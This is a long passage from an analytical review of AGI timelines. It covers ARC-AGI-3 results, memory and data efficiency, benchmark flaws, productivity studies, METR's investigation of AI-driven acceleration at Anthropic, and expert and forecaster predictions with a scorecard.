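Preparation hardly matters to the narrower claim that language models fail when they have to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out what to do. Sceptics could reasonably say this before 2026, but the best models now succeed in games that no outsider has seen, with fewer actions than the human baseline. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games are small, behave predictably and have fixed goals. ARC Prize had said at the launch that full marks would not prove AGI, so it is not changing its standard after the fact.

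### Keeping what they learn

Every ARC-AGI-3 game starts afresh, so even a perfect score would not answer Patel's objection. A model can use what it learned in level two when it reaches level six, but the test does not measure whether it retains those lessons a month later. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for this kind of long-term retention.

One reply is that a model can learn within its context, the text it can take into account at once, without changing its parameters. Models can build a map of an unfamiliar grid from a list of words, and Astra learns a game's rules in the same general way. A long enough context could then hold everything a new employee learns. But if each cell of an ARC-AGI-3 frame uses one token, as OpenAI says it does for its models, a context of a million tokens holds only 244 frames. A year at work would not fit, so the system has to summarise,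 and it may discard a detail before anyone knows it will matter.

Written memory avoids this limit by storing notes outside the model and retrieving them when needed. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that revises its notes as it plays and gives each one a confidence level, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for a rule it has confirmed repeatedly. Without such labels, a wrong guess in the first minute can mislead the model for the rest of the game.

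Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, tested whether one model could use another's notes. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a small and cheap model, scored 37.33 on public ARC-AGI-3 games by itself. With notes that GPT-5.6 had written, it scored 96.42 and produced only a third as much text per game. Agno has a commercial interest in the result, and notes about a game should obviously help anyone who plays that game again. Still, much work consists of doing similar things repeatedly, and a company could copy one agent's notes to thousands of others in seconds, far more easily than people can share experience with their colleagues.

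Patel's saxophone students also had notes, but he argues that some skills cannot be passed on in writing. This seems right for music and perhaps for judging what a particular client will accept. It is less convincing for work on a computer, where an agent can store a skill as a program. Astra's patrol predictor, for example, will work again even if the model running it does not remember how the patrols behave.

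Companies can also retrain their models often. They already release new versions every few months, and developers can use the failures of each version to improve the next. This would work well for a change in tax law that affects every customer, but much less well for the habits of one office, which the developer may never see and the customer may not want to share. Retraining also risks catastrophic forgetting. A network stores everything in the same parameters, so training it on one office's filing system can make it worse at chemistry. Developers reduce the damage by mixing old material into the new training, which makes every update more expensive.

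The most radical reply is that a system trained broadly enough rarely needs to learn anything new. A model trained on every common kind of office work can start a job with the experience that an employee would take years to acquire. *ARC-AGI-3* accepts part of this, arguing, much like Douglas and Bricken, that current models can automate any field where they have enough knowledge and exact feedback. But it adds that their ability to reason depends on what they know about a field, which is not true of people. Broad training could therefore help a lot in automating existing jobs, but it would help less in a new scientific field, where there is nothing yet to train on.

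Researchers could test lasting memory directly by giving a system 100 related games over several weeks, resetting its context between games but letting it keep any notes or parameter changes. If it needed far fewer actions for the last ten games than for the first ten, and people improved no faster, Patel's objection would be much weaker.

### Learning from less data

Children learn to speak from perhaps a thousandth or less of the words a large language model is trained on. Some researchers use the older ARC puzzles to test how little data a machine can learn from.

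In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It solved 44 per cent of the public test puzzles. The training included the worked examples from those puzzles but not the answers. In September, Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reported that a network with 75 million parameters, trained without any ordinary text, solved about 76 per cent with two attempts per puzzle. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip.

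These results are evidence against the idea that neural networks always need enormous amounts of data. But Cognizant's researchers designed the network around the structure of the puzzles, preserving the two-dimensional layout of the grids, and generated extra training examples by altering the existing ones. In Chollet's terms, they reduced the experience the network needed (E) partly by building in more prior knowledge (P). The network solved only about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and can do nothing else, while the largest general models score above 90 per cent and can also write software.

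Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program that uses no neural network and searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of 0.0035 cents each. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 competition, it reached 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard, above the winning score of 24 per cent. Marcus would welcome the improvement from combining the two, though the hybrid remains far behind the best language models.

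### Companies betting on experience

Several new companies hope to build systems that learn more as people do. Chollet and Knoop founded Ndea in 2025 to combine neural networks with searches for short programs, the same general approach that AlexNot uses on a small scale. Investors valued Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, at 32 billion dollars in April 2025. He has described his goal as something like a very capable teenager, which would learn particular jobs after people put it to work. AMI Labs is taking a related approach based on learning from video.

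David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, is betting most directly on Sutton's view. He and Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data will run short and that agents will have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Silver then founded Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly sought about $1 billion from investors in early 2026.

Silver's earlier work is good evidence that a system can surpass people without copying them. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It needed 4.9 million games against itself, about 90 times as many as a professional would play in 50 years at three games a day, so it answers Sutton's complaint but not Chollet's. A machine can play millions of games of Go because the rules are simple and a computer can simulate them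 perfectly. It can't negotiate millions of leases with real landlords, so to learn office work without copying people, a system would need either to learn from far fewer attempts or to have an accurate simulation of the people it deals with.

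## Whether test scores carry over to real work

Even a system that learned office work as quickly as a person would have to work in an office, where clients change their minds, colleagues have to approve the result and somebody is liable for mistakes. Benchmarks leave most of this out. People who expect AGI soon often take rising scores as a sign that AI will soon do a large share of the economy's work. Some critics accept the scores but doubt that conclusion.

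### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI can improve quickly while its effects take decades to arrive. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, rather than as an autonomous superintelligence. They regard electricity as both normal and transformative, so calling AI normal doesn't mean they think it is unimportant.

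They separate the invention of a method from the products built with it, and both from its spread through the economy. In a talk based on the essay, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as one of a product. Some people then start using the product, perhaps to write simple apps, but people and organisations adapt what they do to the technology only later. Factory owners first used electricity to replace the steam engine with one big motor. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory, which took about 40 years.

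Unreliability also slows adoption. In December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent chance of completing software tasks that take a person 4 hours and 49 minutes. It had an 80 per cent chance only on tasks of 27 minutes or less, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Extending the curve through those two points gives a 95 per cent chance only on tasks of about two minutes. That is a long extrapolation from few tasks, and newer models do better, but a hospital would want more than 95 per cent reliability. It would also have to test the system, train its staff and satisfy regulators.

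*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to infer that AI resembles earlier technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually. The effects could be gradual at first and then speed up, perhaps because AI can help with its own adoption. A coding agent can help connect itself to a company's old software, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. But prescribing drugs requires permission that AI can't supply, so the delay may be longer in medicine than in software.

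Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly a reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic change. Someone could accept all of it and still expect AGI within a few years by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which counts only abilities.

### What a passing score leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that benchmarks measure progress in methods and are poor guides to economic usefulness. One example is SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of AI programming. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model changes the project's code, and automatic tests check whether the change works.

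In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The company examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84 per cent unless it happened to write its solutions in the way the tests required.

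OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. The projects are public, so the training data may have included the official solutions too. A score well above 84 per cent is therefore suspicious, because a model that has memorised the official solution can pass even a faulty test.

METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers, who decide what code to accept, would have rejected roughly half of recent AI agents' solutions that passed the tests. If a model passes 80 per cent of the tests, only about 40 per cent of its solutions may be good enough to use as they stand. METR adds that agents might do better with human feedback or a better set-up.

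These errors partly offset each other, since faulty tests make models look worse while memorised answers and lenient tests make them look better. A constant error would also distort the trend in scores less than their level. If maintainers always rejected half of the passing solutions, a doubled score would still mean twice as much usable code. But the longer a benchmark has been public, the more likely models are to have seen it, so memorisation can make progress look faster than it is.

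### Studies of people at work

In a randomised trial in 2025, METR tested how AI affected real programming. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, they took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

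The developers used models from early 2025 and already knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from AI than most people would today. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 per cent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. Many developers kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the follow-up probably missed some of the largest gains.

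The developers' mistake about their own speed also makes surveys hard to trust. Around March 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. METR's *Featured Research* reports that the median answers put the value at 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, and gives reasons to doubt figures that large. In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.5. If the survey's respondents did the same, an answer of 1.4 would mean a small loss and an answer of 2 a gain of about a third. Nobody knows whether people make the same error with newer tools, or when they judge value rather than speed.

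The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on complete jobs. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including animations, architectural plans and video games. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent at the launch succeeded on only 2.5 per cent of the projects, although models already did very well on mathematics tests. This result is weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

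### From more code to more software

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang measured how much of the extra coding done with AI becomes finished software. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*.

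Economists often describe this kind of limit with a formula in which output Y depends on two inputs:

Y ∝ C^a × L^(1−a).

Here C is the amount of code, L is all the other work, such as design, testing and talking to users, and a measures how much code matters. If code rises to 2.8 times its old level and L stays the same, output rises to 2.8^a times its old level, or about 1.3 times when a is 0.25. Ten times as much code would then produce less than twice as many releases. The estimate is rough, since 180 per cent was the largest increase in coding, but the general point, that the other parts of a job limit output when AI speeds up one part, fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument well.

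Large companies show a similar gap between use and results. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This could mean that agents achieve little, or that companies haven't yet reorganised around them. Profit is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. If every company in an industry cuts its costs with AI and competition forces prices down, customers get the benefit and profits may not change.

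Sales by AI companies have grown much faster than these studies would suggest. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. He thinks revenue probably understates the products' value, because competition from free models keeps prices low.

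Part of the acceleration comes from Anthropic, the faster-growing company, making up a larger share of total revenue. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. If OpenAI starts with 60 per cent of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic starts with 40 per cent and grows tenfold, total revenue grows 6.1-fold in the first year and 7.8-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd says the important question is whether Anthropic can keep growing that fast now that it is so large.

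Some of the most widely repeated revenue figures are also hard to check. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to 70 billion dollars, but it relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. Anthropic's figures are firmer, because the company had to publish them before selling shares. They show that customers will pay a great deal for AI, which is evidence against the idea that it is useless outside tests. But they don't measure how much customers gain, because a company that is experimenting with agents pays the same price as one that has found a good use for them.

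### How much of AI research AI can do

A speed-up in AI research would affect AGI timelines more than one in any other kind of work, because better models could speed up the research that produces their successors. AI companies also face few of the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere. Their employees know the models well, get them before anyone else and need no regulator's permission to use them for programming.

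Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, and no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

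This is a rapid change, but it doesn't directly measure how much faster research has become. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it does not lead, or smaller, if people spend much of the time they save on checking. Anthropic also used its own models for the ratings, and it acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI work.

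Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents must therefore have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if the code is as good and as concise as before. He says that others at METR disagree. In the formula above, eight times as much code doubles output if a is a third, but raises it only about 1.7-fold if a is 0.25, the value that fits the figures for software releases. Mowshowitz warns that lines of code are a bad measure of productivity. Code review may be a further bottleneck at Anthropic, since The Decoder reports that staff struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

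Employees' estimates are much higher. When Anthropic seemed to claim that its Mythos model had made staff four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that nobody outside the company knew what the figure meant or how carefully Anthropic had conducted the survey. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Mythos was announced, put the speed-up in research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI at only about 1.6 times. A May review by METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

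### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR then examined Anthropic from the inside from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It had access to scores for unreleased models and records of computing power, and it conducted about 15 interviews with important staff. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

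The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

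METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute more quickly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Claude mostly assisted human researchers and did not do the research alone. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and a company does not speed up as much as each of its employees does.

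Anthropic invited the investigation shortly before selling shares, when evidence of fast progress might have attracted investors. But METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The result also went further than Anthropic's own public risk report in August, which said that AI made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also reviewed that report and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

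The redactions are a more serious weakness. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's full report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed about some of the evidence.

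Outsiders can't easily repeat the main calculation either. Mowshowitz notes that from Anthropic's released models alone, you can still argue that the rate of progress has hardly changed apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear when you add the unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the company finished training three of these between July and October.

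Progress can also speed up because researchers find a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's comparison partly accounts for this, because the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, during the earlier period. But METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Either would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

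METR's central figure also comes from benchmarks, so it has the weakness Narayanan and Kapoor complain about. METR warns that the index measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. A company could double its rate of progress on such tasks without becoming twice as fast at deciding what to study or recognising that an experiment has failed.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

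Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of judgement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended much the same way. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors could have favoured their own approach, but the result fits METR's finding that Claude speeds up human researchers more than it replaces them.

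The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), argues that AI's contribution to research is still too weak to set off an explosion of progress. He notes that OpenAI's newer models had made little progress on the company's tests drawn from real research tasks. The economist Tom Cunningham and his co-authors also think AI does not yet speed up AI research enough for the process to sustain itself. METR describes their July 2026 paper as a model of how this acceleration could happen and whether it could keep itself going.

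AI's speedup of research can sustain itself only if it outpaces the growing difficulty of that research. As an invented example, suppose each doubling of AI's ability needs twice as much research as the one before, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. If each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast, the next one takes 2/1.5, or 1.33, times as long, so progress slows unless the company adds people or chips. If each doubling makes research 2.5 times as fast, the second doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the first and the third takes 0.64 times as long, so progress keeps accelerating.

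METR's November report, which came out after Naam and Cunningham wrote, makes it harder to argue that the feedback is negligible. But a single doubling of the pace is compatible with either case. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know how much each improvement in the models speeds up research and how quickly new improvements become harder to find. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this assessment, which had changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the public version.

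## What forecasters say and how past predictions turned out

In spring 2026, a panel of experts put AGI around 2050. That November, METR found that AI was speeding up AI research, which led several well-known forecasters to move their predicted dates years earlier. Some of this gap is real disagreement, but the forecasters also answered differently worded questions at different times.

### What the surveys asked

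In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76 per cent of researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question gave no date, so someone who expected a new method to produce AGI in 2028 could have given the same answer as someone who did not expect it until 2100.

It is also unclear whether the systems of late 2026 count as the approach these researchers doubted. When they answered, models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length were new or not yet released, so many of the researchers were probably thinking of larger pretraining runs. Companies have since added far more reinforcement learning and elaborate harnesses. The 76 per cent is evidence against today's systems only if these additions are regarded as more computing power for the same language models, rather than as new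 methods. Even then, the researchers may have changed their minds since.

Some researchers think that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough but still expect it soon. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Just over half (52.4 per cent) said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. In the same survey, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five years, a total of 66 per cent. At least 18 per cent must therefore have thought that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already existed or was no more than five years away. With so few respondents, chance alone could shift these figures by about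 ten points.

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked researchers for predicted dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023 to take its latest survey, which Alexander cited on the risk of extinction. About 10 per cent replied, and the group analysed 1,580 answers. It collected them in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026.

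The main question concerned high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. That date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the forecast was 2098. The later date makes little sense, because a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. The survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of a nurse or a judge, while "task" makes them think of something smaller. Anyone who quotes the 2042 date for tasks as the experts' view should also quote 2098.

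The method of analysis also affects the forecast dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each researcher supplies three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. Who agrees to respond may also matter. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he had declined to take part in an earlier round because many questions took the perspective of people who fear AI will destroy humanity. If others who share his view also declined, the results may overrepresent people who take AGI seriously.

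A forecast with a late average date can also include a real chance of an early one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 survey, put the chance that machines would outperform people at every task at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares the forecasts of a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts with those of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the panel is surveyed every month. The institute also questions superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In April and May 2026 it asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters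 Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The median date marks an even chance, so the experts' figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80 per cent.

This standard is much harder to meet than the one Cybernews used. A system could do most office work well and still fall short of a very good professional in a few occupations, so the institute's panel might agree with more of the Cybernews researchers than it appears to from the dates.

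### A forecasting site and a firm sceptic

Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit forecasts, collects predictions of when a weak and a strong form of AGI will arrive. In late July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for the weak form and October 2032 for the strong form. At least 1,800 people had forecast each date. The median for the weak form was later than in August 2025, even though models had improved a great deal in the meantime.

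The median forecast date can move later without forecasters becoming more pessimistic. If they think there is a 25 per cent chance of AGI in any given year, the median date is always about 2.4 years away, so every year without AGI pushes it back by a year. The weak form also depends on an odd set of tests, including a particular kind of Turing test and the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge. A system might be able to pass them long before anyone tests it.

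One sceptic, writing for effective altruists in October 2025, put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1 per cent. Forecasters on Metaculus gave strong AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of the same period, October 2032. The sceptic used a stricter definition, under which AGI must learn from as few examples as a person and be just as reliable and adaptable, but that difference can hardly explain so large a gap.

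The argument was that language models cannot reach AGI, and that a replacement would take more than seven years to invent and develop. A commenter replied that language models had gone from a few obscure papers in 2018 to passing doctoral exams seven years later. The next method may not develop as quickly, but given that precedent, it seems excessive to be nearly certain that it won't.

The sceptic also suggested asking a model to play a video game it had never seen, and pointed out that no model had made a novel scientific discovery. Models have since mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Neither result meets the sceptic's definition of AGI, but someone who gives odds of 1,000 to 1 has to be almost certain of every step in the argument, and some of the evidence for it is now out of date.

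### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, has published several revisions to its forecasts. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027 and superintelligence follows by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By December 2025 the group had a new model with much later dates. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the model's medians as May 2031 for an AI that can do almost all software development by itself and July 2034 for superintelligence.

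The dates then moved earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's time horizons had been growing faster than the group expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described the group's dates as only slightly earlier than before.

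The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on it for research than employ the best human researchers without any AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

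Lifland and colleagues think events are now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) mistakenly says that the group brought its timeline forward by five months. Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher moved about three years earlier, from around 2030 to 2027, according to his post in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

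METR's figures imply that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, and that without AI it would have been only about 1.2 times the old pace. AI therefore multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or roughly 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a multiplier that high by November.

The group therefore ran its model again and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7. In the median one, the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027. But the model had given the 1.7 less than a 4 per cent chance, so the model may be flawed, and the few simulations that matched may be right for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error but could not reach a firm conclusion.

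They also tried simpler methods. Projecting the recent growth in AI's research judgement gave a date between July and September 2027. Projecting employees' estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028, though METR gave this little weight. Most of these methods rely on figures from Anthropic and continue a trend of a year or so, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

A single new measurement can shift such a model's forecast by more than a year. *TasteVal* (2026), published in October, tested how well AI systems choose which experiments to run. It estimated that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as good as human experts by its measure, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Putting the result into the AI Futures model moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

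Ramez Naam thinks such projections depend too much on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, written in November 2026, examines OpenAI's data on the length of real internal research tasks that its models complete 80 per cent of the time. That length grew much more slowly between June and October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or projections from METR's chart implied. Four months at one company is a short record, and Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. But his objection applies to the inference that Lifland and colleagues have to make, from faster progress on tests to AI that can replace researchers.

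Mowshowitz takes a middle position, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He also worries that some people have overreacted to METR's report.

### Whether people with a stake expect AGI sooner

If commercial incentives explain early dates, people at AI companies should expect AGI sooner than equally well-informed people who have nothing to gain. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that the chance of an AI building its successor without human involvement was about 30 per cent by the end of 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră cu privire la* (2026) reports that Altman set March 2028 as OpenAI's internal goal for an automated AI researcher, but admitted that the company might completely fail to reach it.

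| Forecaster | Tie to an AI company | Asked in | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | Co-founder of Anthropic | May 2026 | AI builds its successor alone | Second half of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024 | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| Lifland | Independent forecaster | Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 |
| Metaculus | Open to anyone | July 2026 | Strong form of AGI | October 2032 |
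| AI Impacts survey | Mostly academics | December 2024 | AI better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| Superforecasters | Chosen for past accuracy | Spring 2026 | AI better than very good professionals in all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |

The most useful comparison is between Clark and Kokotajlo, because they made their forecasts a few months apart and about much the same milestone. Clark's company was preparing to sell shares, while Kokotajlo had risked 2 million dollars to be free to criticise OpenAI, but their predicted dates differed by a few months at most. Lifland's date was a year or two later. Since METR's report, both he and Kokotajlo have expected the milestone sooner than Clark did in May.

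Academics and superforecasters gave dates about 14 to 19 years later than Clark's. This fits the incentive argument, but much of the gap must come from differences in the questions. Automating AI research is only one of the many jobs covered by the survey and panel questions. The academics also answered in December 2024, before most of the progress in reinforcement learning.

The early forecasters are also not independent of each other. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small world. Ajeya Cotra of METR, for instance, is married to Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on an OpenAI board. People in this group read the same reports and share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Kokotajlo may also have joined OpenAI because he already expected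 AGI soon.

So money does not seem to explain why people close to the field expect AGI early, since those who gave up the money expect much the same. Shared assumptions or better information might explain it. Separating these from the effect of a financial stake would require asking company staff and academics the same question at the same time. The AI Impacts survey can't do this well because, by its own account, it probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less. In the meantime, past predictions show which group has been closer to the truth.

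### A scorecard

| Who and when | Prediction | Result by its own wording |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained on text is "never going to learn" that an object on a table moves with it | Wrong |
| Marcus, March 2022 | "We may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning" | Wrong about progress, though hedged |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI will solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis in 27 years | Far too late, if human guidance is allowed |
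| Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | Wrong |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | Partly right |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing "90% of the code" in three to six months | Wrong |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the predictions by Musk, Altman and Amodei as missed, along with Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. By September it had settled five forecasts, and the only one that had come true was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the site selects the most prominent predictions, and all five were optimistic, so its score of 20 per cent is little evidence of how sceptics have done.

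Its verdict on Altman seems harsh, because he said only that agents "may" join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies". Programmers did start using agents on a large scale. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed 2.5 billion dollars by early 2026. There is much less evidence that agents changed what companies produced in 2025.

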